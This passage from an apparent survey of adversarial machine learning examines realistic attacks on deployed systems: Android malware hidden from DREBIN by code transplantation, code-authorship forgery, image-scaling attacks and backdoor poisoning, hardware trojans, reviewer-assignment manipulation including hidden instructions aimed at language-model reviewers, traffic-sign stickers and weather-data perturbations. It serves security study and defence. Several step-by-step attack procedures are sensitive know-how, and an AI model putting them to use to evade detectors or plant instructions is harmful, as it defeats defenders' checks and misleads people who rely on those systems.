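$$\exists\, T:\; T(z) \models \Gamma,\; h(\varphi(T(z))) < 0 \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; \exists\, \delta \models \Omega:\; h(x+\delta) < 0 .$$

To prove this, let $\delta$ be the change that the successful transformation makes to the vector. Every change the attacker can make to the object also respects the looser limits on the vector, so $\delta$ satisfies $\Omega$, and it gives a negative score.

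The second theorem gives a sufficient condition. An attack on the object exists if some attack on the vector exists within $\Omega$ and the attacker can also realise every change that $\Omega$ allows:

$$\forall\, \delta \models \Omega \;\; \exists\, T:\; T(z) \models \Gamma,\; \varphi(T(z)) = x + \delta .$$

Pierazzi and colleagues prove this by building up the successful $\delta$ one feature at a time. Someone who uploads an image file meets the condition because he can set every pixel, so for him the vector attack and the real attack are the same. A malware writer comes nowhere near meeting it, but he doesn't need to, since one evasive vector that he can realise is enough. The condition requires all of them because he may not know in advance which one he can build.

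For a defender, the necessary condition is more useful in practice. If he could prove that no vector within $\Omega$ fools his model, he would also have ruled out every real attack, without building any malicious apps. This works only if $\Omega$ contains every change that a real attacker can make. A proof of robustness within a norm limit covers a set that leaves out many of those changes, so the theorem no longer applies.

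### Where a norm fits

Image attacks use one inequality, $\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon$, both to keep the picture from becoming a picture of something else (preserved semantics) and to hide the change from people (plausibility). Using the bound for both is reasonable for photographs, since tiny pixel changes rarely matter to a viewer, although the labelling study by Bartoldson and colleagues suggests that it sometimes fails even at the usual $\varepsilon$.

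For programs, a norm can't stand in for the attacker's constraints, because it measures how far the numbers move, while the attacker is limited by what he can build. Suppose an evaluator of the toy detector allows at most three changed features, an $L_0$ limit of 3. Adding only the two benign features stays within the limit and brings the score to −0.3, so he records a successful evasion. But the attacker can't produce that vector, and the app that carries the two features scores +0.1. The limit also excludes the working attack, which changes four features. The evaluator correctly concludes that the detector is vulnerable, but only by luck. With a limit of one, he would report that the detector is robust, because no single addition takes the score below zero.

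The other norms do no better on a list of zeros and ones. Under $L_\infty$, flipping one entry or ten thousand gives a length of 1. Any limit below 1 therefore rules out every change, and a limit of 1 allows all of them, including deleting whatever makes the app malicious. The $L_2$ length is the square root of the number of flipped entries, so it ranks changes in the same order as $L_0$.

Sound is in between, because a recording is a list of numbers like a picture, but people don't hear all changes of the same size equally well. Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, made this point against earlier audio attacks, whose distortion limits came from work on images. They replaced the norm with a model of human hearing. People can't hear very quiet sounds, and the threshold depends on the pitch.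 A tone also hides quieter sounds at nearby pitches, an effect called masking. MP3 compression uses these thresholds to discard sounds listeners would miss, and Schönherr and colleagues used them to decide where in a recording they could add noise. They attacked Kaldi, a widely used speech recogniser, and got it to transcribe a command of their choice in up to 98% of cases. A ten-second clip took under two minutes of computation. Listeners in their study transcribed the original words correctly, and none could make out the hidden command. But the attackers had full knowledge of the recogniser and fed the audio file straight into it, so the result doesn't show that the command would work when played through a loudspeaker in a room. Hearing thresholds are a better measure than a norm when an attacker has to hide a sound from people in earshot, but he needs neither if nobody is listening.

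### Hiding Android malware

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their account by building an attack on DREBIN, which classifies apps with a linear support vector machine that adds up one weight per feature, much as the toy detector does. They also attacked Sec-SVM, a hardened version by Demontis, Biggio, Arp, Rieck and others that caps the size of every weight. If no weight can exceed 0.5, for instance, an attacker must add at least four benign features to bring an app's score from 1.6 to below zero. Demontis and colleagues had measured the benefit of the cap by how many features an attacker must change.

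The attack copies code from harmless apps into malicious ones, a technique called software transplantation. The preparation goes as follows.

1. Take the 500 features that count most strongly as benign, and for each one find five harmless apps that contain it.
2. From each of these apps, cut out the code that refers to the feature, everything that this code calls, and the statements that set up its parameters.
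3. Insert each piece into a nearly empty app and record which features appear, which gives an estimate of the side effects.
4. Throw away any piece whose features add up to a malicious score.

To disguise a malicious app, the program ranks the stored pieces by how much each would lower that app's score, ignoring features the app already has. It skips any piece that adds more than one permission, or one that Android classes as dangerous. It selects from the remaining pieces until their combined effect would make the score low enough, then inserts them all and checks the result. The inserted code must not interfere with the malware, so it sits behind a condition that is always false. Because an ordinary tool for deleting dead code would detect a simple condition of that kind, the researchers built each condition from a random logic puzzle that is almost certainly unsolvable but hard for a program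 to prove unsolvable. They generated 100 million of these puzzles as a test, and all came out false. They also installed and launched every altered app on an emulated phone.

Their dataset contained 152,632 benign and 17,625 malicious apps from 2017 and 2018. They trained on about two thirds and tested on the rest, which included 5,952 malicious apps. DREBIN's standard classifier detected 5,330 of those and the hardened one detected 4,108. The hardened classifier therefore missed 31% of the malware before any attack, compared with 10% for the standard one. The researchers altered only the apps that a classifier had detected. Both classifiers then labeled as benign every altered app that the researchers managed to generate against them. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds.

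Evading the hardened classifier did require many more changed features, as Demontis and colleagues had intended, but this added little work for the attacker because one transplanted piece can carry many features at once. The apps that got past it differed little in ordinary statistics from those that got past the standard classifier. Nearly all of them stayed within the range that covers 99.7% of benign apps, although a range that wide is easy to stay within. Pierazzi and colleagues concluded that counting changed features overstates the robustness of the hardened classifier, which is the error one would expect from the toy example when a norm is too strict.

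The figure of 100% leaves out apps on which the tool crashed. Transplantation relied on FlowDroid, a research program for analysing Android apps. In an appendix, the researchers report that against the standard classifier FlowDroid ran without errors 89.5% of the time when the attacker aimed for a score just below zero, and 85% when he wanted a safety margin. Against the hardened classifier, the shares were 80.4% and 73.3%. If every crash counts as a failed attack, the success rate is between 73% and 90%. The researchers attribute the crashes to bugs, which a determined attacker could fix, and an attacker who loses a quarter of his apps can still use the rest. However, the tool failed more often when the attack had to insert more code, so the hardened classifier may have made the attack a little harder in practice.

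The attackers also had perfect knowledge of the classifier and ranked the pieces by its exact weights. The experiment did not test an attacker who has to estimate those weights from his own data, as Biggio and colleagues had in 2013, so it gives little evidence of how a less informed outsider would fare. DREBIN also examines an app's code without running it. The transplanted code never runs, so a detector that monitored the running app would record the same behaviour as before.

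The random split of the data is a subtler issue. Malware changes over time, and three of the four researchers had shown in an earlier project, Tesseract, that a detector looks better than it is if it trains on apps from the same months as the test apps. They chose a random split here because, with a split by date, they could not have told whether an app escaped because of the attack or because the detector was out of date. They also argue that a random split is the hardest case for the attacker, which is plausible, since the detector has trained on apps from the same period. The detection rates before the attack are probably too high for the same reason. They used only one split because running all the configurations took about a month.

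Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues (2025), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space [Extended Version]*, report similar results on 150,000 apps from 2016 and 2018. They replace the requirement that an attack be robust to preprocessing with a requirement that it leave no artifacts. All four of the original researchers took part, joined by Quiring and Arp, so the paper refines the team's earlier work and is not an independent replication. They also add a study of adversarial training, though whether training on unrealistic examples protects against realistic ones is a separate question.

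A defender can also use the constraints on an attacker. An attacker who can only add code cannot evade a classifier whose malware score never falls when a feature appears, because no benign addition can cancel out a malicious feature. Incer and others built a detector of this kind, called monotonic, for Windows malware. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, it raised many false alarms and cut detection by 13% on average, and choosing features that are hard for an attacker to change took considerable manual work. Instead of adding harmless code to malware, an attacker might also transplant a small piece of malicious code into a large harmless app. Pierazzi and colleagues left that for later because nobody had a collection of apps with the malicious lines marked.

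### Disguising the author of a program

The Braunschweig attack needed far less knowledge of its target, a program that recognises who wrote a piece of code. Quiring and colleagues considered two attackers, a programmer who wants to publish code anonymously and a malware writer who wants investigators to blame somebody else. They assumed that both could submit code to the program and see its scores, but knew nothing about its features or training data.

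They wrote 36 transformations that change a program's style but not its behaviour. One replaces a `for` loop with a `while` loop, and others rename variables or swap one output function for an equivalent one. They ruled out the usual tricks for making code unreadable, because a reader would notice them, and left the layout alone, because anybody can change it with a formatting tool. In a side test, a classifier that used only layout recognised 27.5% of the programmers before automatic formatting and 4.5% after.

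Choosing among the transformations is a search problem with no gradient. Trying single changes and keeping the best one also fails, because one change on its own often doesn't affect the score. The researchers used Monte-Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo also used to play Go, and treated each transformation as a move in a game. The search starts from a promising or little-explored version of the code and tries several sequences of up to five moves. It submits each resulting program to the system and records the score for every earlier version on the path. After a set number of rounds, it makes the move with the best average score and starts again from there.

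The test data were 1,632 C++ files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight problems in the 2017 Google Code Jam, a programming competition. The researchers rebuilt two leading recognition methods, which identified the right programmer with 90.4% and 88.4% accuracy. The attack reduced the accuracy of both to about 1%. Getting code attributed to a particular programmer was harder. In tests on pairs drawn from 20 programmers, the attack succeeded in 77.3% of attempts against one method and 81.3% against the other when it had two samples of the target's code to imitate. Without the samples, it succeeded in 71.2% and 69.1%.

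The files had 74 lines on average, and most attacks added, removed or changed fewer than five. For one of the two methods, most of these small edits altered about half of all the features, because that method weights its counts so that a minor change affects many features. A norm limit on the feature vector would have excluded most of these attacks as too large, though a programmer comparing the two files would see only a few edited lines.

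The researchers checked the other constraints less thoroughly. Every altered program gave the same output as the original on the competition's test file, but that doesn't prove they behave alike on other inputs. One transformation, for instance, replaces text of any length with a fixed-size array. To check plausibility, the researchers gave each of 15 students and professionals six files, told them that three had been altered, and asked which. The participants were right 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. With only 90 judgements, that difference could reflect either luck or a weak ability to spot forgeries. The professionals did no better than average. A real investigator also wouldn't be told that half the files had been altered.

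An investigator might well keep the recognition system private, leaving the forger without scores to guide his search. Quiring and colleagues tested this case against the method that had held up better. They trained a substitute on other files by the same programmers, attacked it, and submitted the results to the original system, which attributed the code to the chosen programmer in 52% of cases. This result matters most for a tool that could help to accuse someone of writing malware, because the forger needs only public samples of the victim's code and no access to the tool.

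## The demand to study the deployed system

Whether a forger can see a recognition program's scores depends on how the investigators run it. How they run it is part of the program's deployment context, meaning everything around a model that affects what an attacker can do and what happens when the model makes a mistake.

| Part of the context | How it can help an attacker | How it can hinder him |
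|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Its flaws let him change the input just before the model receives it | Compression or resizing may erase a small change |
| Sensors | He can tamper with the source of the data | A moving camera films his sticker from many distances |
| Hardware | Somebody in the supply chain can alter the chip | A closed device keeps the model's parameters from him |
| Other software | The code that combines several models has faults of its own | It can block a user after repeated failures |
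| People | Too many false alarms wear out the analysts | Somebody may notice the trick or ignore the model's output |
| Rate of attacks and cost of errors | A rare attack is hard to find among false alarms | An error that costs the victim little may not be worth causing |

Testing the model alone can therefore mislead in either direction. The deployment context may neutralise a weakness found in testing or make it worse, and it may also give the attacker a route that does not depend on how robust the model is.

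### From the laboratory to the network

Security researchers met this problem in intrusion detection years before adversarial examples became popular. In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked why hardly anyone ran machine-learning detectors on real networks, although academics had published many. These detectors learn a profile of normal traffic and flag whatever departs from it.

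Sommer and Paxson mostly blamed the setting. Learning methods are good at recognising activity similar to their training data, but operators want to find attacks that nobody has seen. Ordinary traffic varies so much that an unusual connection is usually harmless. An analyst who learns only that a connection is unusual doesn't know what happened or what to do about it. Errors also do more harm than in book recommendation, where a wrong suggestion matters little.

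A detector's usefulness depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, of which ten are attacks. A detector that catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless connections would look excellent in a paper, but it would raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and ten true ones. At five minutes per alarm, analysts would need over 80 working hours a day to check them all. In practice they would raise the threshold or stop reading the alerts, and either choice helps the attacker. Clean and robust accuracy don't reveal this problem because they are measured on test sets with similar numbers of examples in each class. Security researchers later listed laboratory-only evaluation among the common pitfalls of their own field.

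Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) came to similar conclusions about deep learning in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*. The team, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, attacked products with millions of users and had full access to the systems. They found that the weak point was often the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. For example, one model might be supposed to reject invalid inputs before another processes them. If the first model lets an invalid input through, the second works on data unlike anything in its training set, and its behaviour can give an attacker useful information. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix such a fault.

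Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even when they knew every component and all the model's parameters. Defenders can therefore benefit from blocking a user after several suspicious inputs, a measure that no robustness benchmark counts. An attacker whose attempts each have a 10% chance of success will eventually get through if he can keep trying, but his chance is only about 27% if the system blocks him after three failures. Because perfect security is usually out of reach, security practitioners have aimed since the 1970s to make attacks not worth the effort.

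The team concluded that the small perturbations most researchers study are not a significant concern for deployed systems. Readers can't check this expert testimony because the team did not name the products or publish success rates, but it matches what Gilmer and colleagues had argued from published cases.

### Pictures that change when they shrink

Most image networks accept pictures of one fixed size, 224 × 224 pixels for many popular designs, so software has to shrink anything larger. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) found in *Seeing is Not Believing* that an attacker can prepare a picture that turns into a different one when it is shrunk. In their example, a person who opens the file sees a sheep, but the network receives a picture of a wolf.

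Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, worked out why this is possible. Software that shrinks an image calculates each output pixel from a few input pixels. In one of their examples, a row of nine pixels is reduced to two. The common bilinear method places its two sampling points 4.5 pixels apart and uses a window only two pixels wide around each, so the first output pixel is the average of input pixels three and four, and the second is a copy of pixel seven. The other six pixels have no effect. An attacker who wants the output to be 200 and 50 sets pixels three and four to 200 and pixel seven to 50, and leaves the rest unchanged.

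With a real picture, the same thing happens in both directions. If the software shrinks each side by a factor $\beta$ and uses a window of width $\sigma$, with $\sigma < \beta$, the share of pixels that matter is roughly

$$\left(\frac{\sigma}{\beta}\right)^2 .$$

The simplest method, nearest neighbour, copies single pixels, so $\sigma = 1$. When it reduces a picture of 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, $\beta$ is 4 and only one pixel in sixteen affects the result. An attacker who changes only those pixels controls the small picture completely.

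The attack works like this:

1. Find out which shrinking method the target uses and what size it shrinks to. The common software libraries offer only a handful of methods, so an outsider can try them one by one with test images.
2. Choose a source picture $S$ for people to see and a small target picture $T$ for the model to receive.
3. Find the smallest change $\Delta$ to $S$ that makes the shrunken result match $T$:

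$$\min_{\Delta}\; \|\Delta\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\mathrm{scale}(S+\Delta) - T\|_\infty \le \varepsilon .$$

4. Submit $S + \Delta$.

Unlike in the image benchmarks, the limit $\varepsilon$ here keeps the small picture close to the attacker's target. The attacker makes the change to the large picture as small as he can, but that change has no fixed limit. He needs no knowledge of the network, its features or its training data. Xiao and colleagues found that nearly all the default shrinking methods in three popular deep-learning frameworks were vulnerable. The attack also worked on commercial image services from Microsoft, Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, where they had to infer the settings from outside. Baidu's service labelled one of their sheep pictures "Grey Wolf" with a score of 0.94.

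A norm-bounded test of the network can't detect this weakness, because it usually starts from a picture already at the network's input size. The wolf differs from a small picture of the sheep by far more than any perturbation limit in use. Even a network with perfect robust accuracy would output "wolf", which is the correct label for the picture it received.

To remove the cause of the attack, the defence of Quiring and colleagues finds the pixels that the shrinking method will use and replaces them, before shrinking, with values taken from their neighbours. The neighbours still show the sheep, so the shrunken picture does too. To get around this, the attacker would have to alter the neighbours as well, and then people would start to see the wolf. Alternatively, a developer can choose a method that averages every pixel in a block, so that no small group of pixels controls the result. Quiring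 and colleagues report that their defence also stopped attackers who knew about it. They could analyse the problem completely because shrinking is a short, fixed calculation, far easier to reason about than a deep network, whereas no comparable analysis exists for defences against ordinary adversarial examples.

So far, image-scaling attacks have been more of a warning than a threat. When TU Braunschweig (2020) announced the defence, Rieck said that nobody had reported a real attack of this kind. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* (2021) argues that the defences easily block the attack on its own, and examines how an attacker might combine it with adversarial examples against the model. In *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Quiring, Müller and Rieck (2023) report that they can reliably detect an attack that replaces the whole downscaled image, even if the attacker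 adapts to the detector, and that detection remains strong when the attack replaces only part of the image.

Shrinking images can also make a weakness in the model worse. Someone who contributes training images can plant a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever an input contains a certain trigger. A person who looks through the images might notice the trigger. *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks* (2020) uses the shrinking step to hide such manipulations, so that they appear only in the small images the model trains on and not in the full-size ones a person checks.

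### Altered chips and chosen reviewers

Backdoors can also come from the hardware. *Hardware Trojan Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018) proposed that someone might alter the chip that runs a network, and gave the example of a drug seller who profits when a diagnostic device recommends his product too often. Warnecke, Speith and colleagues built such an attack into a commercial accelerator, a chip that speeds up machine learning, in *Evil from Within* (2023). Their added circuit does nothing until the attacker programs it, which he can do after the chip is in use. It then makes the chip run a slightly different model. Because the chip has little memory to spare, they designed a backdoor that changes only a few of the model's parameters. They demonstrated it on a traffic-sign recognition system.

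The attack alters the chip but leaves the model file and all the software clean, so inspecting them reveals nothing, and robust accuracy measured on other hardware doesn't describe the model that the altered chip runs. The experiment shows that the attack is feasible on one commercial product. Very few people could carry it out, since it requires access to the chip's design or manufacture. For a traffic-sign system, someone with that much access might find easier ways to do harm.

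Large conferences use software to match submitted papers with reviewers, largely by comparing the text of each submission with what the reviewers have written. In *No more Reviewer #2*, Thorsten Eisenhofer, Erwin Quiring and colleagues (2023) attacked this software by editing papers to get the reviewers they wanted and avoid the ones they didn't. Their method alternates between the two spaces that Pierazzi and colleagues distinguished. It computes which word frequencies to change, edits the document to produce those changes, and checks the result. In a simulation of a real security conference, they could add and remove chosen reviewers without access to the conference's system, and the edited papers still looked plausible.

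Here the attacker wants a favourable review, and the model's output is only a step towards it. He may have other ways to get one, and the conference's rules affect which he chooses. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) compares two tricks available to authors when a language model writes the reviews. Hidden instructions in the paper break most conferences' rules and lead to rejection if the organisers find them. Having a language model rewrite the paper once also raises the scores, and it breaks no rule. An author who worries about his reputation would choose the rewrite, but a study of attacks on the model might well concentrate on the hidden instructions. Organisers can also change the conditions an attacker faces. *Vulnerability of Text-Matching in ML/AI Conference Reviewer Assignments to Collusions* (2024) reports that a conference platform added safeguards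 in response to its findings, and that a major AI conference has since used them.

### Stickers on traffic signs

Commercial cars provide the best evidence that a deployed system can be harder to attack than its model. Academics had published several sticker patterns that stop a recognition model from detecting a traffic sign, but they had tested them almost entirely on academic models. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) borrowed or rented four recent cars from best-selling brands in the United States. They drove the cars past altered signs on the roof of a car park and checked whether the dashboard displayed the sign.

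They tested the three published attacks that had shown some ability to transfer between models, preparing each on two public models. The cars recognised stop signs, speed-limit signs or both, which made five pairs of car and sign, and 30 combinations of attack, model and pair. They ran each combination three times. The attack failed every time in 28 combinations and succeeded every time in the other two, both of which involved the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, against an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

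One reason may be how the cars store what they detect. Wang and colleagues showed a sign for one to three seconds, took it away for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed it. For a car with this kind of memory, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment of the approach, because a single detection is enough. Someone who puts up a fake sign has to succeed only once. If a sticker works with probability $x$ at each of $m$ moments, the chances over the whole approach are

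$$P(\text{hide}) = x^m \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{fake}) = 1 - (1-x)^m .$$

With $x = 0.5$ and $m = 5$, a test that averages over single video frames would give both attacks 50%, but hiding succeeds about 3% of the time and faking about 97%. When Wang and colleagues rescored hiding attacks made with full knowledge of the model to account for this effect, the success rates fell from 56.8% to 6.6%, from 87.1% to 45.1% and from 47.5% to 5.2%. A fake-sign attack from one of the same papers rose to 87.6%. The same feature therefore protects against hiding but makes faking more dangerous, and the road tests covered only hiding.

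The formulas multiply the probabilities as if each moment were independent. A sticker that has just worked will probably work again a moment later, so the true hiding rates are likely higher than these estimates.

Memory doesn't fully explain the road test results either. The one car that was fooled has memory, and the one car without it resisted every attack. The cars' models may differ too much from the public models the researchers used to prepare the stickers.

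The test speed also favoured the cars. For safety, Wang and colleagues drove at 5 miles per hour, which gives a car about 22 seconds to detect a sign over 50 metres. At 30 miles per hour, it would have under four seconds. If a sticker has a 90% chance of working at each moment and the car needs one second to register a sign, then by the formula above the sticker would hide the sign on about 9% of approaches at 5 miles per hour and about two thirds at 30.

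The study also does not rule out an attacker who buys the model of car he wants to fool and adjusts his stickers until they work. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial car in real driving conditions. That fits the study's result for the one vulnerable car, which the attacks fooled more often than they fooled academic models. The 6.67% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular car. It also does not measure harm, because a driver who looks at the road can still see a stop sign with stickers on it. A car that brakes or accelerates on its own in response to signs would be a more serious target.

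### Noise in the weather data

Realistic attackers have so far rarely needed to keep their changes small in the sense that benchmarks use, but in weather forecasting they do. Google's GenCast predicts the weather from two successive states of the atmosphere, each a grid of 65,160 points with more than five million values. Weather services build the grid by combining readings from about a hundred satellites with those from balloons, ships, aircraft and ground stations, a step called data assimilation. An attacker who controls one satellite, whether a hacker or the state that operates it, has little influence on any single value. The attacker also has to hide the changes in ordinary measurement error, because quality checks discard readings that look implausible.

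Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck (2025), in *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting*, derived their size limit from this situation. With about a hundred satellites, an average one should account for more than 1% of the total observation error. That error is usually larger than the background error, the gap between the previous short-range forecast and the final estimate, which they could measure. They then allowed the attacker to raise the noise by at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation, well below the average satellite's share. The changes to each variable also had to average zero. In that case, their standard deviation across the $N$ grid points is

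$$\sigma_v = \frac{\|\delta_v\|_2}{\sqrt{N}} \le \epsilon ,$$

which is an $L_2$ limit like the one in the image benchmark, except that the number comes from an argument about satellites.

Imgrund and colleagues tried to create a false forecast of extreme weather two days ahead for 100 cities. Their attack follows the gradient of an approximate version of GenCast, because the full model takes 40 steps per prediction and differentiating through all of them requires too much computation.

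| Forecast | Noise needed for an extreme forecast, on average | Change at the 0.25% limit | Chance that a test notices the noise needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wind | about 0.08% | 30.7 m/s | 3.07% |
| Temperature | about 0.08% | 24.6 °C | 2.96% |
| Rain in 12 hours | under 0.05% | 221 mm | 0.20% |

The attack could also hide real extreme weather. In 2005 data, it moved Hurricane Katrina's predicted path away from New Orleans, and in a 2020 forecast it removed Cyclone Amphan's rain. It was less convincing for the European heat wave of 2006, where the altered forecast gave temperatures of 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea during a record summer. A forecaster would have noticed this, though the attacker could have aimed for a more plausible temperature.

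Imgrund and colleagues describe the attack as changing less than 0.1% of the measurements, but the percentages in their experiments limit the amount of noise, which can affect every value on the grid. Their results also don't support their conclusion that statistical detection can't work. The detection test assumes that the defender knows the normal noise level exactly, which favours the defender, but it checks only whether the total noise has increased. An optimised perturbation has a pattern, so a test for patterns might do better.

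The way GenCast is deployed makes some attacks on it easier and others nearly impossible. It is realistic to assume that an attacker has perfect knowledge of the model, because the leading forecasting models are public. If a weather service kept its model secret, an outsider would have to learn about it from its forecasts. With one forecast every 12 hours, a modest black-box attack of 1,000 queries would take 500 days. A weather service could also check extreme forecasts against a conventional simulation of the atmosphere, which would expose some invented storms. But if an attack removed a storm from the forecast, nobody would have a reason to check.

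By the standard of the previous section, the attack is still incomplete. Imgrund and colleagues changed the assimilated grid, but a satellite operator controls only his own readings, which assimilation blends with everyone else's. They acknowledge this and argue that their limit on the amount of noise is strict enough to make up for it. They also expect future systems to learn directly from raw observations, which would remove the gap. But the limit doesn't show that one satellite can produce the particular pattern the attack needs. The operator would also have to keep up the manipulation as new forecasts replace old ones. Imgrund and colleagues recommend delaying large-scale use of such models unless the data sources are fully trustworthy. A weather service would want to see someone alter one satellite's readings, run them through a real assimilation system, and still get the false storm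 before it gave up a more accurate forecast on those grounds.

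## Whether robustness inside a norm carries over to realizable attacks

Imgrund and colleagues based their size limit on what one satellite operator could do. Few norm limits are based on a specific attacker's abilities. The limit in the CIFAR-10 benchmark rests on an assumption about what alters a photograph, and researchers have since applied the same type of limit to changes in loan applications, network traffic and Windows programs. A model that withstands every change within such a limit may still fail against the changes a real attacker makes.

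### Two sets of inputs

Take an object $z$ with the vector $x = \varphi(z)$ and the true label $y$. Let $B(x)$ be the vectors within the norm limit, and let $R(x)$ be the vectors that a real attacker can produce by changing the object:

$$B(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\| \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad R(x) = \{\varphi(T(z)) : T(z) \models \Gamma\}.$$

A model is robust on a set if it outputs $y$ for every vector in it. When $R(x)$ lies inside $B(x)$, a model that is robust on $B$ is also robust on $R$. Write $A_B$ and $A_R$ for the true robust accuracy on each set. Then

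$$R(x) \subseteq B(x) \text{ for every } x \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; A_B \le A_R .$$

If $B$ lies inside $R$, the inequality turns round, and a good score on $B$ promises nothing about $R$.

| How the sets relate | Example | If the model is robust on B | If an attack on B succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| R inside B | A satellite operator who must stay under the noise limit | He fails too | He may be unable to produce that pattern |
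| B inside R | Someone who uploads an image and can set every pixel | He may succeed with a larger change | He succeeds |
| Partial overlap | An app author who can add code but not remove it | No conclusion | He succeeds only if he can build that app |
| Nothing shared but the original | An app described by zeros and ones, with an $L_\infty$ limit below 1 | No conclusion | No app has the vector that worked |

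Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that norm-bounded tests are a minimal test. Their argument belongs in the second row. It holds for the uploader but not for the app author.

A guarantee ends at the edge of $B$, but actual robustness may not. Consider a linear detector that flags an input when $w \cdot x + b$ is above zero, and suppose that it is robust to every change of $L_2$ length up to $\varepsilon$. Its score must then be more than $\varepsilon\|w\|$. An attacker who moves a distance $r$, at an angle $\theta$ to the most damaging direction, lowers the score by $r\|w\|\cos\theta$. The detector therefore withstands him whenever

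$$r\cos\theta \le \varepsilon .$$

If $\cos\theta$ is 0.2, the attacker can move up to five times the norm limit and still fail. Robustness can therefore carry over to an attacker who exceeds the limit, depending on how far he moves and in which direction. Deep networks and decision trees have no such formula, so researchers have to test this experimentally.

### Text, botnets and Windows malware

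In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues at the University of Luxembourg tested whether a developer can protect a model against realistic attacks by training it on unrealistic ones, which take less compute to generate. They call any training on adversarial examples hardening. For each of three tasks, covering seven datasets in all, they hardened one copy of a model on unrealistic examples and another on the same number of realistic ones, then ran realistic attacks on both.

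In the text task, a small language model classified film reviews, tweets and news items. The realistic attacks, TextFooler and PWWS, replace words with synonyms, turning "poorly executed comedy" into "faintly executed comedy". The unrealistic attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters and produces "pKorly executed comedy". DeepWordBug has no norm limit, so this part of the study tests unrealistic examples in general.

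The botnet task was to detect traffic from hijacked computers with a neural network. Dyrmishi and colleagues knew of no attack that produces actual botnet traffic, so they used FENCE, which changes traffic statistics while keeping them consistent with each other. If the number of packets rises, for example, so does the number of bytes. The unrealistic attack was ordinary PGD with an $L_2$ limit.

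For malware they used AIMED, which edits a Windows program, runs the result in a sandbox to check that it still works, and breeds new versions from the most promising ones. They hardened the detector on three other attacks: PGD, a genetic search that ignores rules about the features, and the same search with rules. One rule is that a file's total count of imported functions can't be smaller than the number of imports flagged individually.

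The table gives the share of realistic adversarial examples that each model classified correctly.

| Task and data | Realistic attack | No hardening | Unrealistic hardening | Realistic hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | TextFooler | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Film reviews | PWWS | 12.22% | 19.57% | 27.51% |
| Offensive tweets | TextFooler | 11.56% | 19.2% | 43.21% |
| Offensive tweets | PWWS | 18.45% | 28.01% | 44.95% |
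| News items | TextFooler | 16.07% | 17.29% | 26.14% |
| News items | PWWS | 32.37% | 39.87% | 45.72% |
| Botnet, Neris | FENCE | 0.00% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Rbot | FENCE | 84.85% | 100% | 100% |
| Botnet, Virut | FENCE | 70.84% | 100% | 100% |
| Windows malware | AIMED | 76.25% | 75.35% to 76.83% | 95.24% |

Hardening on unrealistic examples gave complete protection against the botnet attack, some protection for text and almost none for malware. Training on four times as many misspelled sentences didn't make the text models as robust as realistic hardening had, and four times as many malware examples didn't improve the detector. Hardening on examples from the rule-following search, all of which satisfied the rules, gave 75.75%, slightly below no hardening at all.

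The two-set argument predicts the botnet result. FENCE and PGD had the same $L_2$ limit in training, so the vectors FENCE can produce lie inside the ball that PGD searches. A botnet operator has no such limit on his traffic, and the 100% result doesn't apply to one who changes it more. The Rbot detector was also poor to begin with. Its ROC AUC was 63.52, on a scale where guessing gives 50 and perfect sorting gives 100.

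Whether a text attack is unrealistic depends on the target. A spelling checker caught 87.4% of the successful DeepWordBug examples and 7.31% of the TextFooler ones, and Dyrmishi and colleagues took this as proof that the misspellings are unrealistic. But spammers misspelled words for years to get past filters, and odd spelling is common on Twitter. "Faintly executed comedy" passes a spelling checker, though a reader might well stop at it. Even the models hardened on synonyms got more than half of the attacked texts wrong.

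Each task also used a different hardening method, which weakens the comparison across tasks. The botnet network saw fresh adversarial examples throughout training. The text models had one ordinary pass through the data and then four passes on adversarial examples. The malware detector, a random forest (a large set of decision trees that vote), got a fixed batch of 1,500 examples and one round of retraining. These differences may explain some of the gap between botnets and malware. PGD can't attack a forest directly, because a forest has no gradient, so the researchers ran it on a substitute neural network. Hardening with the genetic search, which needs no gradient, helped just as little, so the substitute doesn't explain the failure.

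### Direction and strength

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the results by comparing the direction and strength of realistic and unrealistic perturbations. They measured direction by cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two attacks push an example the same way and 0 when they push it at right angles. They measured strength by dividing the distance an attack moved an example by the distance to the nearest genuine example of the class the attacker wanted.

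| Data | Cosine similarity | Strength, unrealistic | Strength, realistic | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.84 | Partial |
| Offensive tweets | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.80 | Partial |
| Botnet, Neris | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.49 | Complete |
| Botnet, Rbot | 0.97 | 0.06 | 0.09 | Complete |
| Botnet, Virut | 0.90 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Complete |
| Windows malware (PGD) | 0.39 | 0.02 | 42.26 | None |

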